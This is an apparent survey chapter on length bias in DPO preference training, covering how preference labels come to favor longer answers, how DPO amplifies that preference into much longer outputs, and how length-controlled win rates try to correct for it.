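Early stopping, which Raheja and Pochhi list as a remedy for overoptimization, does not change the loss. It can do no better than the best checkpoint of the run, which at a small β can come so early that most of the preference data goes unused. In the Pythia experiment by Huang and colleagues, choosing β = 0.05 and stopping DPO after one epoch would have closed nearly all of the gap between DPO and χPO, with 55.8 percent for DPO against 56.5 percent for the best χPO result.

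Raising β also lowers quality by keeping the policy close to the reference policy even where the learned reward is right. In the summarization experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the other methods at β = 0.1 ended closer to the reference policy than IS-DPO did and had lower win rates, which suggests that they had not moved far enough to reach their best performance.

χPO has a similar cost, and it can be large. Suppose the best response has a probability of 0.1 percent under the reference policy and a reward 1 higher than every other response. At β = 0.1, the DPO optimum gives it 96 percent, while the χPO optimum gives it 0.9 percent. χPO would need a β of about 0.002 to reach 50 percent. This caution is valuable if the high reward is a mistake and expensive if it isn't, and the preference data may contain too few examples of such a response to tell.

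No penalty can supply that missing information. The upper bound that Aouad and colleagues derived also applies to these methods, so a better penalty can bring a policy closer to the bound but not past it. How far DPO falls below the bound has to be measured, and comparisons at a shared β exaggerate the gap. Im and colleagues provide a more informative comparison because they tuned the methods separately, and they found that N-DPO beat DPO by 0.9 to 3.3 points.

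## How a preference for length gets into the labels

The methods in the previous section limit how far a policy moves from its reference policy, but the labels largely determine the direction. In many preference datasets, the chosen responses are slightly longer than the rejected ones. Park and colleagues measured this difference, in tokens, for two datasets that many DPO experiments use.

| Dataset | Chosen, mean | Rejected, mean | Chosen, median | Rejected, median |
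|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue | 79.6 | 75.7 | 57 | 51 |
| TL;DR summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | 36 | 34 |

Both differences are small compared with the standard deviation of length, which is about 74 tokens in the dialogue data and 14 in TL;DR. If the two lengths in a TL;DR pair were independent and normally distributed, the chosen summary would be longer in only about 56 percent of pairs. Chosen responses also tend to be longer in other preference datasets. In Human-155k, for example, the chosen response was shorter in 40.3 percent of pairs, according to *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026).

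A difference like this can arise in two ways. The judge may favor the longer of two equally good responses, or the developer may take the chosen responses from a source that happens to write longer ones.

### Judges that favor the longer answer

Longer answers often contain more information, so their higher win rate doesn't establish a bias toward length. A better test is to change the length of one answer, keep everything else as similar as possible, and see whether the verdict changes.

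In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how answer length affects practicing lawyers' judgments. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. The better answer in a pair was almost always longer, so the researchers reversed the gap by generating new versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the best answer by about as many words as the originals had been shorter. Twelve lawyers then judged 300 pairs they had seen before, now with the longer versions of the weaker answers. The best answer's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

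If the change only reversed the effect of length, then length accounts for the whole 26.7-point drop in the best answer's win rate, having added 13.3 points before the change and subtracted 13.3 after it. Length would then explain about two thirds of the best answer's original 20.3-point lead over 50%. However, a longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, and the researchers acknowledge that the test can't separate this from a bias toward length. In the original comparisons, the lawyers' preference for the better answer didn't grow with the gap in word count, so they may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was.

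Padding an answer without adding substance comes closer to isolating the effect of length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make answers to 100 user questions wordier, then to rewrite the wordy versions back into plainer ones, so that both answers in each pair had been rewritten. Reward models and general-purpose language models chose the wordier version 60.1 percent of the time, and their choices often conflicted with the majority vote of three people. The content wasn't perfectly constant, though. In the paper's example about the benefits of exercise, the longer version adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day.

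Model judges differ widely in how they treat padding. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them on 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the correct verdict was a tie. The score below is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
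| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no preference. In 25 other pairs, the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88 percent of the time, so neither model rejected answers just for being long. Four of the five also strongly preferred answers with Markdown formatting to plain prose with the same content. When longer answers also have more formatting, it can be hard to tell whether a judge prefers the length or the formatting.

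*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent measurement. Four language models summarized 200 news articles, and four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, compared the summaries. The longer summary won 74 percent of the decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 to 14 words longer on average. When the summarizing models revised their drafts to a fixed length, the average gap fell to about one word and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57 percent. Length or something closely tied to it therefore explains much of the original advantage. But the extra words in the first drafts may have carried extra facts, so the 74 percent isn't a measure of bias alone.

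In contrast, a large test in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found little verbosity bias. All 21 of its model judges scored below 0.011 on MT-Bench, a standard set of conversation prompts. GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest score (0.010), was also one of the four judges in the news experiment. The paper cautions that its result depends on one rubric and one way of measuring length differences. The two experiments don't strictly contradict each other, because they used different tasks and measures, but a judge that shows little length bias on one test may still be biased on other tasks.

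The preference can be much stronger when a model trained with DPO serves as the judge. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), such a model generated new responses, and its own implicit reward ranked them to make pairs for another round of training. The chosen responses averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Subtracting a small length penalty from the implicit reward before ranking brought the average difference to −21 characters. Without such a correction, a preference for length learned in one round can enter the labels for the next.

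### Pairs whose better source writes more

A dataset can favor length even if no judge compares the responses. One inexpensive way to build preference pairs is to give each prompt to a large model and a small one from the same family, and always label the larger model's response as chosen. This method relies on the larger model being better on average, but the labels also reflect any other consistent difference between the two models, such as response length.

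*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) measured this for length by applying the method to the prompts of an existing DPO dataset. In that dataset, several models had written the original responses and a language model had ranked them.

| Source of chosen and rejected responses | Chosen response longer | Median difference (characters) |
|---|---|---|
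| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B and 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B and 1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B and 1B | 44% | −8 |

The skew toward longer responses therefore depends on the models. A rule that always picks the longer response would match more than 80 percent of the labels in the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs, but would do slightly worse than guessing in the OLMo 2 pairs.

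Curci and colleagues derive how well any yes-or-no feature predicts the label when the same two models write every pair. If a fraction p₁ of the larger model's responses have the feature and a fraction p₂ of the smaller model's do, the best rule based on that feature alone is right with probability

1/2 + |p₁ − p₂|/2,

counting ties as coin flips. Suppose 80 percent of the larger model's responses exceed 300 words and 30 percent of the smaller model's do. Guessing that the response over 300 words is the chosen one then gives the right label 75 percent of the time. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because the two models' habits stay the same.

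Drawing the responses from many models weakens the pattern, because the wordier model in a pair is then sometimes the worse one, but the pattern remains if better models also tend to write more. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for a family of open models, describes preference data built in two ways. When a GPT model judged the responses, the chosen one was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs. When a stronger model supplied the chosen response and a weaker model the rejected one, the chosen one was at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs. Both figures are for the data before filtering.

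Filtering a dataset can change its length balance. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* describes several automatic methods for keeping the most useful tenth of Human-155k. With one of them, TracIn, which estimates how much each training example affects the model, the share of pairs favoring the shorter response rose from 40 to 81 percent. In a random tenth, the share stayed at 40 percent. A developer who checks the length balance only before filtering may therefore train on a subset with the opposite skew.

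Pair construction can also create shortcuts other than length. Curci and colleagues found that DPO on pairs from just two models generally improved benchmark scores less than DPO on the original dataset. The OLMo 2 pairs also did poorly, despite having almost no difference in length between chosen and rejected responses. For some pairs of models, formatting marks alone could separate most chosen responses from rejected ones.

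### Why the votes can't separate bias from quality

When longer answers win more often in a dataset, some of that advantage may be deserved. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want more detail. Sometimes they explicitly ask for a longer answer. The right correlation between length and preference may therefore not be zero.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that the votes alone can't settle this. They extend the Bradley-Terry model by giving each annotator k a bias θₖ toward responses with some attribute, such as being long. Let δ(y) be 1 if response y has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Annotator k then prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

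σ( [r(x, y₁) + θₖδ(y₁)] − [r(x, y₂) + θₖδ(y₂)] ).

If two annotators repeatedly compare a long answer with a short one, their votes could reflect the long answer's reward or their own bias toward length. We can't determine from the votes alone how much each contributes, because adding any constant c to the reward of every long response and subtracting c from every annotator's bias leaves the probability of each vote unchanged.

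| | Length is only a bias | Length has real value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of long answer minus short | 0 | 1 |
| First annotator's bias | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Second annotator's bias | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| First annotator picks the long answer | 82% | 82% |
| Second annotator picks the long answer | 62% | 62% |

The two accounts predict identical votes, so more votes from these annotators could not help us choose between them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about preference data in general, that a feature with no real value can be indistinguishable from one that matters, however large the sample. The first annotator's bias exceeds the second's by 1 in both accounts, however, and Ferrara and colleagues prove that such differences can be recovered from the votes as long as the annotators' comparisons overlap enough.

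The two accounts imply different optimal policies. If the annotators' preference for the long answer is only a bias, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds of the long answer against the short one. If the long answer really has a reward advantage of 1, the optimal policy multiplies those odds by exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Standard DPO has no term for bias, so it treats the annotators' whole tendency to pick long answers as reward.

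Real data pose the same problem. In MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, Ferrara and colleagues looked at pairs in which one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The longer answer won about 73 percent of the time (log-odds of 0.99). This result fits two explanations equally well: the extra length made the answers better and annotators had no average bias toward length, or annotators had such a bias and the extra length did not make the answers better.

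Settling the question requires information beyond the votes. Padding experiments provide some of this information by assuming that the added words are worthless, but a judge may not be biased toward padded text in the same way as toward ordinary long answers. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgments from annotators known to be unbiased, but this requires another way to establish that those annotators are unbiased.

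### Testing the labels' effect on training

The cleanest way to test the effect of length-biased labels would be to run DPO twice on the same pairs of responses, once with labels that favor length and once with labels balanced for length. No one seems to have published this experiment.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) describes DPO runs that started from the same 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model but used different parts of UltraFeedback. Training on pairs whose chosen response was longer went much like training on the full dataset. Training on pairs whose chosen response was shorter gave very different implicit rewards on the same test set, which the paper describes as collapsing. But the two subsets contain different prompts and responses, so length may not be the only cause.

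Ferrara and colleagues had more control over the labels, but they studied first names rather than length. They added a signature with a first name to each UltraFeedback response and simulated 60 annotators. On average, the annotators favored names associated with women by about 1.0 in log-odds, close to the advantage of long answers in MultiPref. The reference policy chose such names about half the time. After DPO, a model with 0.5 billion parameters chose them 96 percent of the time. Training on the same pairs and votes with a bias term added to the loss reduced this to 55 percent. Because the names had nothing to do with quality, the biased votes must have caused the shift. The effect may differ in size for length, which depends on choices throughout a response, while a name takes only a few tokens.

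They also ran the comparison for length, using MultiPref's real votes. The same small model's answers averaged 289 tokens before preference training, 385 after DPO, and between 335 and 341 with the bias term, depending on the version. The term removed about half of the increase. But by their theorem, no one can tell from the votes whether that half was the part caused by bias.

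## How DPO turns a small length preference into much longer answers

DPO can double the length of a model's answers even when the chosen responses in its training data are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Park and colleagues found this with the dialogue and TL;DR data, where chosen responses are on average 3.9 and 2.7 tokens longer than rejected ones, respectively.

### Answers longer than the training data

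Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on each dataset with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, then sampled 256 answers to held-out prompts from each model. On average, the answers were about twice as long as the responses in the data, and many were far outside the usual range of lengths. Models trained with a smaller β wrote longer answers.

This happens surprisingly early in training. In a dialogue run with β = 0.1, answers became almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's within the first 10 percent of an epoch. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Over the rest of the two epochs, length and KL divergence kept rising, but the win rate did not improve. GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, so the early gain may partly reflect that bias.

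*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* reports a more extreme result with the same model. After DPO on the dialogue data with β = 0.05, answers averaged 250 tokens with a generation limit of 256, so nearly all ran close to the limit. The model always took the most probable next token, which can cause repetition, so sampled answers might have been shorter.

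DPO usually lengthens answers less in larger and newer models. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained six models on UltraFeedback and measured the average length in tokens of the models' AlpacaEval 2 answers.

| Starting model | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 220 | 266 | +21% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 452 | 487 | +8% |
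| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 167 | 235 | +41% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 326 | 393 | +21% |
| Qwen2 7B, fine-tuned | 173 | 204 | +18% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 373 | 437 | +17% |

DPO doesn't always make answers longer, though. On MT-Bench, it shortened Qwen2 7B Instruct's answers from 359 to 321 tokens. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance* reports almost no change for Llama 3 8B Instruct (421 to 422 tokens), although Liu and colleagues found a 21 percent increase with the same dataset and β. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), DPO shortened one model's answers from 1,254 to 921 tokens and another's from 580 to 533, while both models' win rates rose. Any explanation of why DPO lengthens answers therefore has to allow for runs in which it doesn't.

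### How a small preference grows

Part of the growth follows from the DPO objective. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant, so at β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.1 between two responses adds 1 to the difference in their log-probabilities.

To see what this does to length, suppose that the labels depend on nothing else. The lengths in the dialogue data are close to an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean and whose median is 69 percent of its mean. If chosen and rejected lengths are independent and exponential, with means of 79.6 and 75.7, the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a reward per token of

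1/75.7 − 1/79.6 = 0.000647.

This is a tiny preference. An answer 100 tokens longer than its rival wins only 51.6 percent of the time. But if the reference policy's answers have the same length distribution as the chosen responses, the optimal policy's average length is

1 / (1/79.6 − 0.000647/β).

TL;DR lengths are closer to a normal distribution. For a normal distribution, the same reasoning gives an increase of δ/β, where δ is the average difference between chosen and rejected lengths. With δ = 2.7 and β = 0.1, the increase is 27 tokens.

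| | Dialogue (tokens) | TL;DR (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses | 80 | 38 |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.5 | 89 | 43 |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.1 | 164 | 65 |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.05 | no finite average | 92 |

At β = 0.1, these rough calculations predict about as much growth in length as Park and colleagues observed. At β = 0.05 on the dialogue data, the reward for each extra token outweighs the reference policy's tendency to stop, which is consistent with answers reaching the 256-token limit. On TL;DR the prediction is too low. At β = 0.5 it is 43 tokens, but *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance* reports an average of 54.

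The calculation also assumes that every extra token is worth the same, even at lengths that hardly occur in the data. A judge who slightly prefers a 100-token response to an 80-token one may not prefer a 400-token response to a 300-token one. But if few pairs contain such long responses, the labels do little to correct the model's preference for length, and the policy can extrapolate the trend beyond the range that judges have checked.

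The calculation can't explain how fast the change happens, because it describes only the optimal policy, not the path training takes. It also treats length as the only feature, while a real model learns many features at once.

### What the implicit reward reveals about length

Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on the preference pairs, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of its variance (the R² of a linear fit) on the models' own answers, including those from models trained with a length penalty. They conclude that the length bias appears mainly on out-of-distribution responses, where the policy exploits it.

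They argue that the DPO policy is optimal for its implicit reward, so any exploitation must come from that reward. The policy is optimal by construction, because the implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities. The same is true of every policy, including one that has learned nothing about length.

A related problem with the regression is that longer answers tend to have higher implicit rewards even if the policy has no preference for length. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and when the policy writes the response itself, each token adds a non-negative amount on average (the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions).

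Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly between two equally good words at every position, and the trained policy picks the first 80 percent of the time. The chance of stopping stays the same, so answers do not get longer. The log-ratio of the trained policy's own answers still grows by 0.19 per token on average, reaching about 19 for a 100-token answer and 39 for a 200-token answer. If lengths have a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 50, length explains about 67 percent of the variance in the implicit reward. An R² of 30 to 46 percent between length and implicit reward is therefore not enough to establish a preference for length.

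The weak correlation on the preference pairs is ambiguous too. In the same example, text written by the reference policy loses 0.22 per token on average, so longer responses have lower implicit rewards. A real preference for length could offset this loss and leave almost no correlation.

The regression shows that length and implicit reward rise together on the model's own answers, but not whether either causes the other or something else causes both. The change in answer length is more direct evidence that the policy favors length. Scoring short and padded versions of the same answers would test the implicit reward itself while keeping most of the content fixed.

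### Adding up log-ratios over tokens

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance* instead attributes part of the problem to DPO's summing of log-ratios over tokens. If every token has a log-ratio of 0.02, a 300-token response totals 6 and a 100-token response totals 2, a gap of 4 even though the responses don't differ per token. The paper argues that DPO therefore overestimates the reward of a longer chosen response and gives such pairs more influence on training. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, likewise treats the longer response's larger sum as a bias.

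The paper's arithmetic is right, but the effect on training depends on the sign of the margin. At β = 0.1, a gap of 4 gives a margin of 0.4 when the longer response is chosen and −0.4 when it is rejected. DPO weights each pair by σ(−margin), which is 0.40 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. Positive log-ratios therefore make DPO give less weight to pairs with a longer chosen response, the opposite of what the paper suggests.

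With a log-ratio of −0.02 per token, the weights are reversed. This may be the more realistic case, since DPO often lowers the probability of both responses. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) plotted the loss of 1,000 pairs against the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses. The loss was large when the chosen response was longer and small when it was shorter, as negative log-ratios would produce. They also conclude that DPO concentrates on pairs with longer chosen responses, so this part of the explanation may hold even though the reward of those responses is too low rather than too high.

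But if the labels favored short and long responses equally, the extra weight would mostly restore the probability that long responses had lost. The average loss would be lowest when length made no difference to the margin, so the sum alone doesn't create a lasting preference for length. The sum is also correctly derived, because the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities.

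Assuming a constant log-ratio per token is also a simplification. Shao and colleagues compared three instruction-tuned models with their DPO-trained versions and found that the KL divergence was largest at the early tokens and then declined. If the log-ratio starts at 0.02 and halves every 50 tokens, the gap between the 300-token and 100-token responses is about 0.3, compared with 4 if it stays at 0.02.

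Liu and colleagues give a different argument for why DPO is sensitive to length, using the calculation with which Yan and colleagues explained falling probabilities. The gradient with respect to a response's probability is larger for the less probable response, which is usually the longer one. They argue that DPO therefore mainly raises the chosen response's probability when that response is longer. When the rejected response is longer, DPO mainly lowers its probability without favoring the shorter one. As before, the gradients no longer differ in size when taken with respect to log-probabilities, so the argument is inconclusive.

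The experiments also suggest that the sum is not the main cause. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method that keeps the sum but doesn't produce unusually long answers. Ferrara and colleagues tested SamPO, a method that compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses. If unequal token counts were the main cause, SamPO should have reduced lengthening. Instead, a 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 421 tokens with SamPO and 385 with standard DPO. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods gave almost the same length. SamPO did better in the paper that introduced it, where a 13-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 339 tokens, compared with 372 for DPO. That was still well above the initial average of 262.

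DPO can also amplify a preference unrelated to length, as it did with the first names in Ferrara and colleagues' signed responses.

### Length as an easy feature to learn

A model can write longer answers by stopping less often, but writing more accurate ones requires many changes that depend on the prompt. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO learns length quickly and then fails to learn more complex features of quality. The timing of their dialogue run fits this account, as does the fact that a length penalty allowed the win rate to improve throughout training.

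Rafailov and colleagues extended the regression to three sizes of Pythia on the TL;DR data, fitting the log-ratio of each model's own summaries to their length at every checkpoint. Length explained much more of the variance in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. It also explained more at every size when the KL budget was small. They hypothesize that a model relies more on simple features such as length when it has limited capacity or can't move far from its reference policy.

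Answers get longer as β falls and the policy moves further from the reference policy, so the regression result doesn't mean that a small KL budget makes them longer. The regression measures the share of the variation in log-ratios that length explains, and that share can fall while length's contribution grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that length accounts for 4 of 8 units of variance near the reference policy and 20 of 80 units further away. Its share falls from 50 to 25 percent, but its contribution is five times as large.

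The finding about KL budgets is better evidence than the R² values from Park and colleagues, because the automatic accumulation of log-ratios would produce the opposite trend. In the earlier two-word example, length explains about 15 percent of the variance for a policy that picks the first word 60 percent of the time, and about 67 percent for one that has moved further and picks it 80 percent of the time. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained a larger share of the variance for policies that had moved less, so accumulation alone can't explain their result. Plausibly, length dominates the early changes and other features matter more later.

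The effect of model size is harder to interpret because the smallest model drifts further at the same β, so some of its higher R² could come from accumulation. The regression also covers only one family of models and one summarization dataset.

Liu and colleagues offer further evidence that more capable models depend less on length. Their method gives less weight to tokens beyond the length of the shorter response, and a weight of 1 is standard DPO. The weight that gave the best benchmark results was 0.3 for Llama 2 13B Chat, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B Instruct. They infer that Llama 2, which they consider the least capable, is the most sensitive to length. But under standard DPO, its AlpacaEval 2 answers grew by only 8 percent, less than those of the other two. Because the weights were chosen for benchmark results, they don't directly measure how strongly DPO lengthens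 answers.

### Why length grows more than Markdown

Ferrara and colleagues compared length and Markdown formatting on MultiPref, where annotators favored long answers and answers with Markdown almost equally (log-odds of 0.99 and 0.98). If DPO simply amplified any easy feature that the labels favor, Markdown should spread as readily as length.

| Model | Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
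| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Average tokens | 289 | 385 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Answers with Markdown | 58.3% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Average tokens | 310 | 378 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answers with Markdown | 56.0% | 56.7% |

The increases in length were many times larger than the variation between training runs, while both changes in Markdown use were within that variation. The models still learned something about Markdown. In the smaller model, the implicit reward predicted held-out judgments 6.6 percentage points more accurately when only one answer had Markdown than when both or neither did. The corresponding difference for length was 12.6 points. In the larger model, the differences were 6.7 points for Markdown and 9.5 points for length.

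One possible reason is that longer answers often contain more formatting, so a model can match many of the labels that favor Markdown by favoring length instead. Ferrara and colleagues also adjusted the Markdown rates for answer length, so the rates exclude any extra formatting that came only from writing more.

Similar changes in the policy can also affect average length much more than the rate of Markdown use. A model can stop at any token, so the effect of a small change in the probability of stopping accumulates over an answer. If that probability is 1 percent at each token, answers average 100 tokens. Halving it doubles the average to 200, while each of the other tokens becomes only about 0.5 percent more probable. Doubling the odds of using Markdown from a starting rate of 58.3 percent raises the rate to only 73.7 percent, and the rate can never exceed 100 percent.

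In this simple model of stopping, a 33 percent increase in the smaller model's answer length requires its stopping probability to fall by a quarter. Raising the odds of Markdown by the same 33 percent would increase its use to about 65 percent, which is within the 95 percent interval for the measured rate (56.5 to 67.1 percent). For the larger model, the same calculation gives 60.9 percent, slightly above the interval's upper limit of 60.1 percent. DPO may therefore have changed the preferences for length and Markdown by more similar amounts than the increases of 96 tokens and 3.5 percentage points suggest.

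## Telling longer answers from better ones

DPO often makes a model's answers longer, and many judges favor longer ones. A higher win rate can therefore come from better answers or just from longer ones, and as answers keep getting longer, their length can hide a decline in quality.

### How a biased judge changes the curve

As an invented example, suppose an unbiased judge's log-odds of preferring the trained model's answers to a fixed set of answers are 0.4d − 0.05d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Quality then peaks at d = 4 and returns to its starting level at d = 8. Suppose also that answers lengthen in proportion to d. A judge that favors longer answers adds 0.1d to the log-odds, and one that favors shorter answers subtracts 0.1d.

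| Distance d | Unbiased judge | Judge favoring length | Judge favoring brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 68% | 74% | 61% |
| 4 | 69% | 77% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 78% | 56% |
| 8 | 50% | 69% | 31% |

The preference for length moves the peak from d = 4 to d = 5. Stopping at d = 5 is a small error, because true quality is still close to its best. The error is more serious at d = 8, where the model is no better than at the start but still wins 69 percent of comparisons.

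How far the peak shifts depends on how fast answers are still getting longer near it. If they have already reached a generation limit, the bias raises the win rate but doesn't move the peak. If most of the growth comes early, the win rate can jump and then level off, which is how Park and colleagues explain the early peak in their dialogue run.

A judge can also have the opposite bias, especially if its prompt asks for concise summaries. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did when its prompt asked only which summary better covered the important points. They wrote a second prompt that also asked which summary was more concise, and compared GPT-4's choices under both prompts with human votes. The table gives win rates against the best summaries from a model trained with reinforcement learning (RL).

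| Summaries from | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned model | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| RL, more random sampling | 13% | 12% | 17% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 rated DPO slightly worse than reinforcement learning, although people preferred DPO. The concise prompt brought the DPO win rate closer to the human one, but did not increase GPT-4's agreement with people on individual DPO summaries (67 percent, compared with 70 percent with the simple prompt).

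The 2024 scaling study largely followed this setup, so its judge may also have had instructions to value brevity. If so, increasingly long summaries could have made the measured decline start too early or look too steep. The added length probably didn't cause the decline, because Rafailov and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in runs with a length penalty.

### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the model's answer, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that length easily changes this rate. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50 to 64.3 percent, while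 asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9 percent.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction x:

P(model wins on x) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γₓ ).

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length is associated with winning. The last term adjusts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline, where γₓ is that difficulty and ψ is its effect on this comparison. The tanh function makes extra length count for less as the difference grows, so a difference of one standard deviation contributes 0.76φ and a difference of two contributes 0.96φ.

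Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties γₓ once, from many models together. They then fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the others' scores. Finally, they remove the length term by setting Δ to zero, predict the win probability for every instruction again, and average the predictions.

For example, suppose a model has θ = 0.2 and φ = 0.8, and the benchmark has only two instructions.

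| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty term, ψγₓ | −0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Length difference, Δ/s | 1 | 2 | |
| Length term | 0.61 | 0.77 | |
| Predicted win rate | 58% | 74% | 66% |
| Prediction with Δ = 0 | 43% | 57% | 50% |

The model seems to win two thirds of the time, but the regression attributes its whole advantage to length.

In the test with detailed and concise prompts, the correction narrowed the baseline model's range of scores from 22.9–64.3 percent to 41.9–51.6 percent. On the leaderboard, a Mistral model trained with DPO, which gave the best of 16 sampled answers, fell from 34.9 to 30.0 percent. Its answers were 28 percent longer than the baseline's. An older GPT-4 model, whose answers were 44 percent shorter than the baseline's, rose from 15.8 to 30.2 percent.

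The corrected scores also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the evidence for an improvement is modest (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also favor longer answers, so a high correlation doesn't prove that the correction removed the bias.

### What the correction misses

A length-controlled win rate can still depend on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO to obey word limits. Its length-controlled win rate varied from 23 to 29 percent when only the limits in its instructions changed. Some of this difference may reflect answer quality, because a tight limit can force a model to leave out something useful. But a developer can gain several points by finding the length that scores best, without training a better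 model.

The regression can also fail to separate length from quality. If a model writes more on the questions it answers best, φ captures some of that real advantage, and the correction removes it. Conversely, it can attribute losses caused by bad answers to length. A developer could exploit this by cutting most answers to a few characters and keeping only strong answers of about the baseline's length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7 percent but the corrected rate was 25.9 percent. Penalizing large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 percent.

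The regression also needs the length difference to vary enough across instructions. If all of a model's answers are between one and two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the tanh function stays between 0.76 and 0.96, and the regression can barely distinguish the length term from a constant. With the difficulty term left out, φ = 1 and θ = 0 predict nearly the same verdicts as φ = 0 and θ = 0.86, but the first fit gives a corrected win rate of 50 percent and the second gives 70 percent. The penalty on φ favors the second fit, which leaves the length advantage in the score. This could be a problem for DPO models whose answers are nearly all longer than the baseline's.

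It is also debatable how much of the length effect a correction should remove. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in an answer. Its experiments suggest that length affects verdicts through information mass. Comparing answers at equal length may therefore remove an advantage that users value.

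### Comparing answers of similar length

A simpler check is to compare models whose answers have about the same average length. Park and colleagues plotted win rate against average length for models trained with different settings. If two models write answers of the same average length, the one with the higher win rate is probably better, even if the judge favors length. A model that wins more often with longer answers could be benefiting from that bias. At similar average lengths, some models trained with a length penalty had win rates close to 20 percent higher than plain DPO on dialogue and close to 15 percent higher on summaries.

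A comparison can still be unfair when two models' answers have the same average length. One model may always write 100 words, while the other writes 20 words half the time and 180 the other half. If the judge's preference for length levels off as answers get longer, the bias helps the two models by different amounts.

Another approach is to include the desired length in the instructions. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* does this for 802 AlpacaEval instructions, setting the word limit to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. An answer over the limit loses automatically, and a judge compares any other answer with that shortest one.

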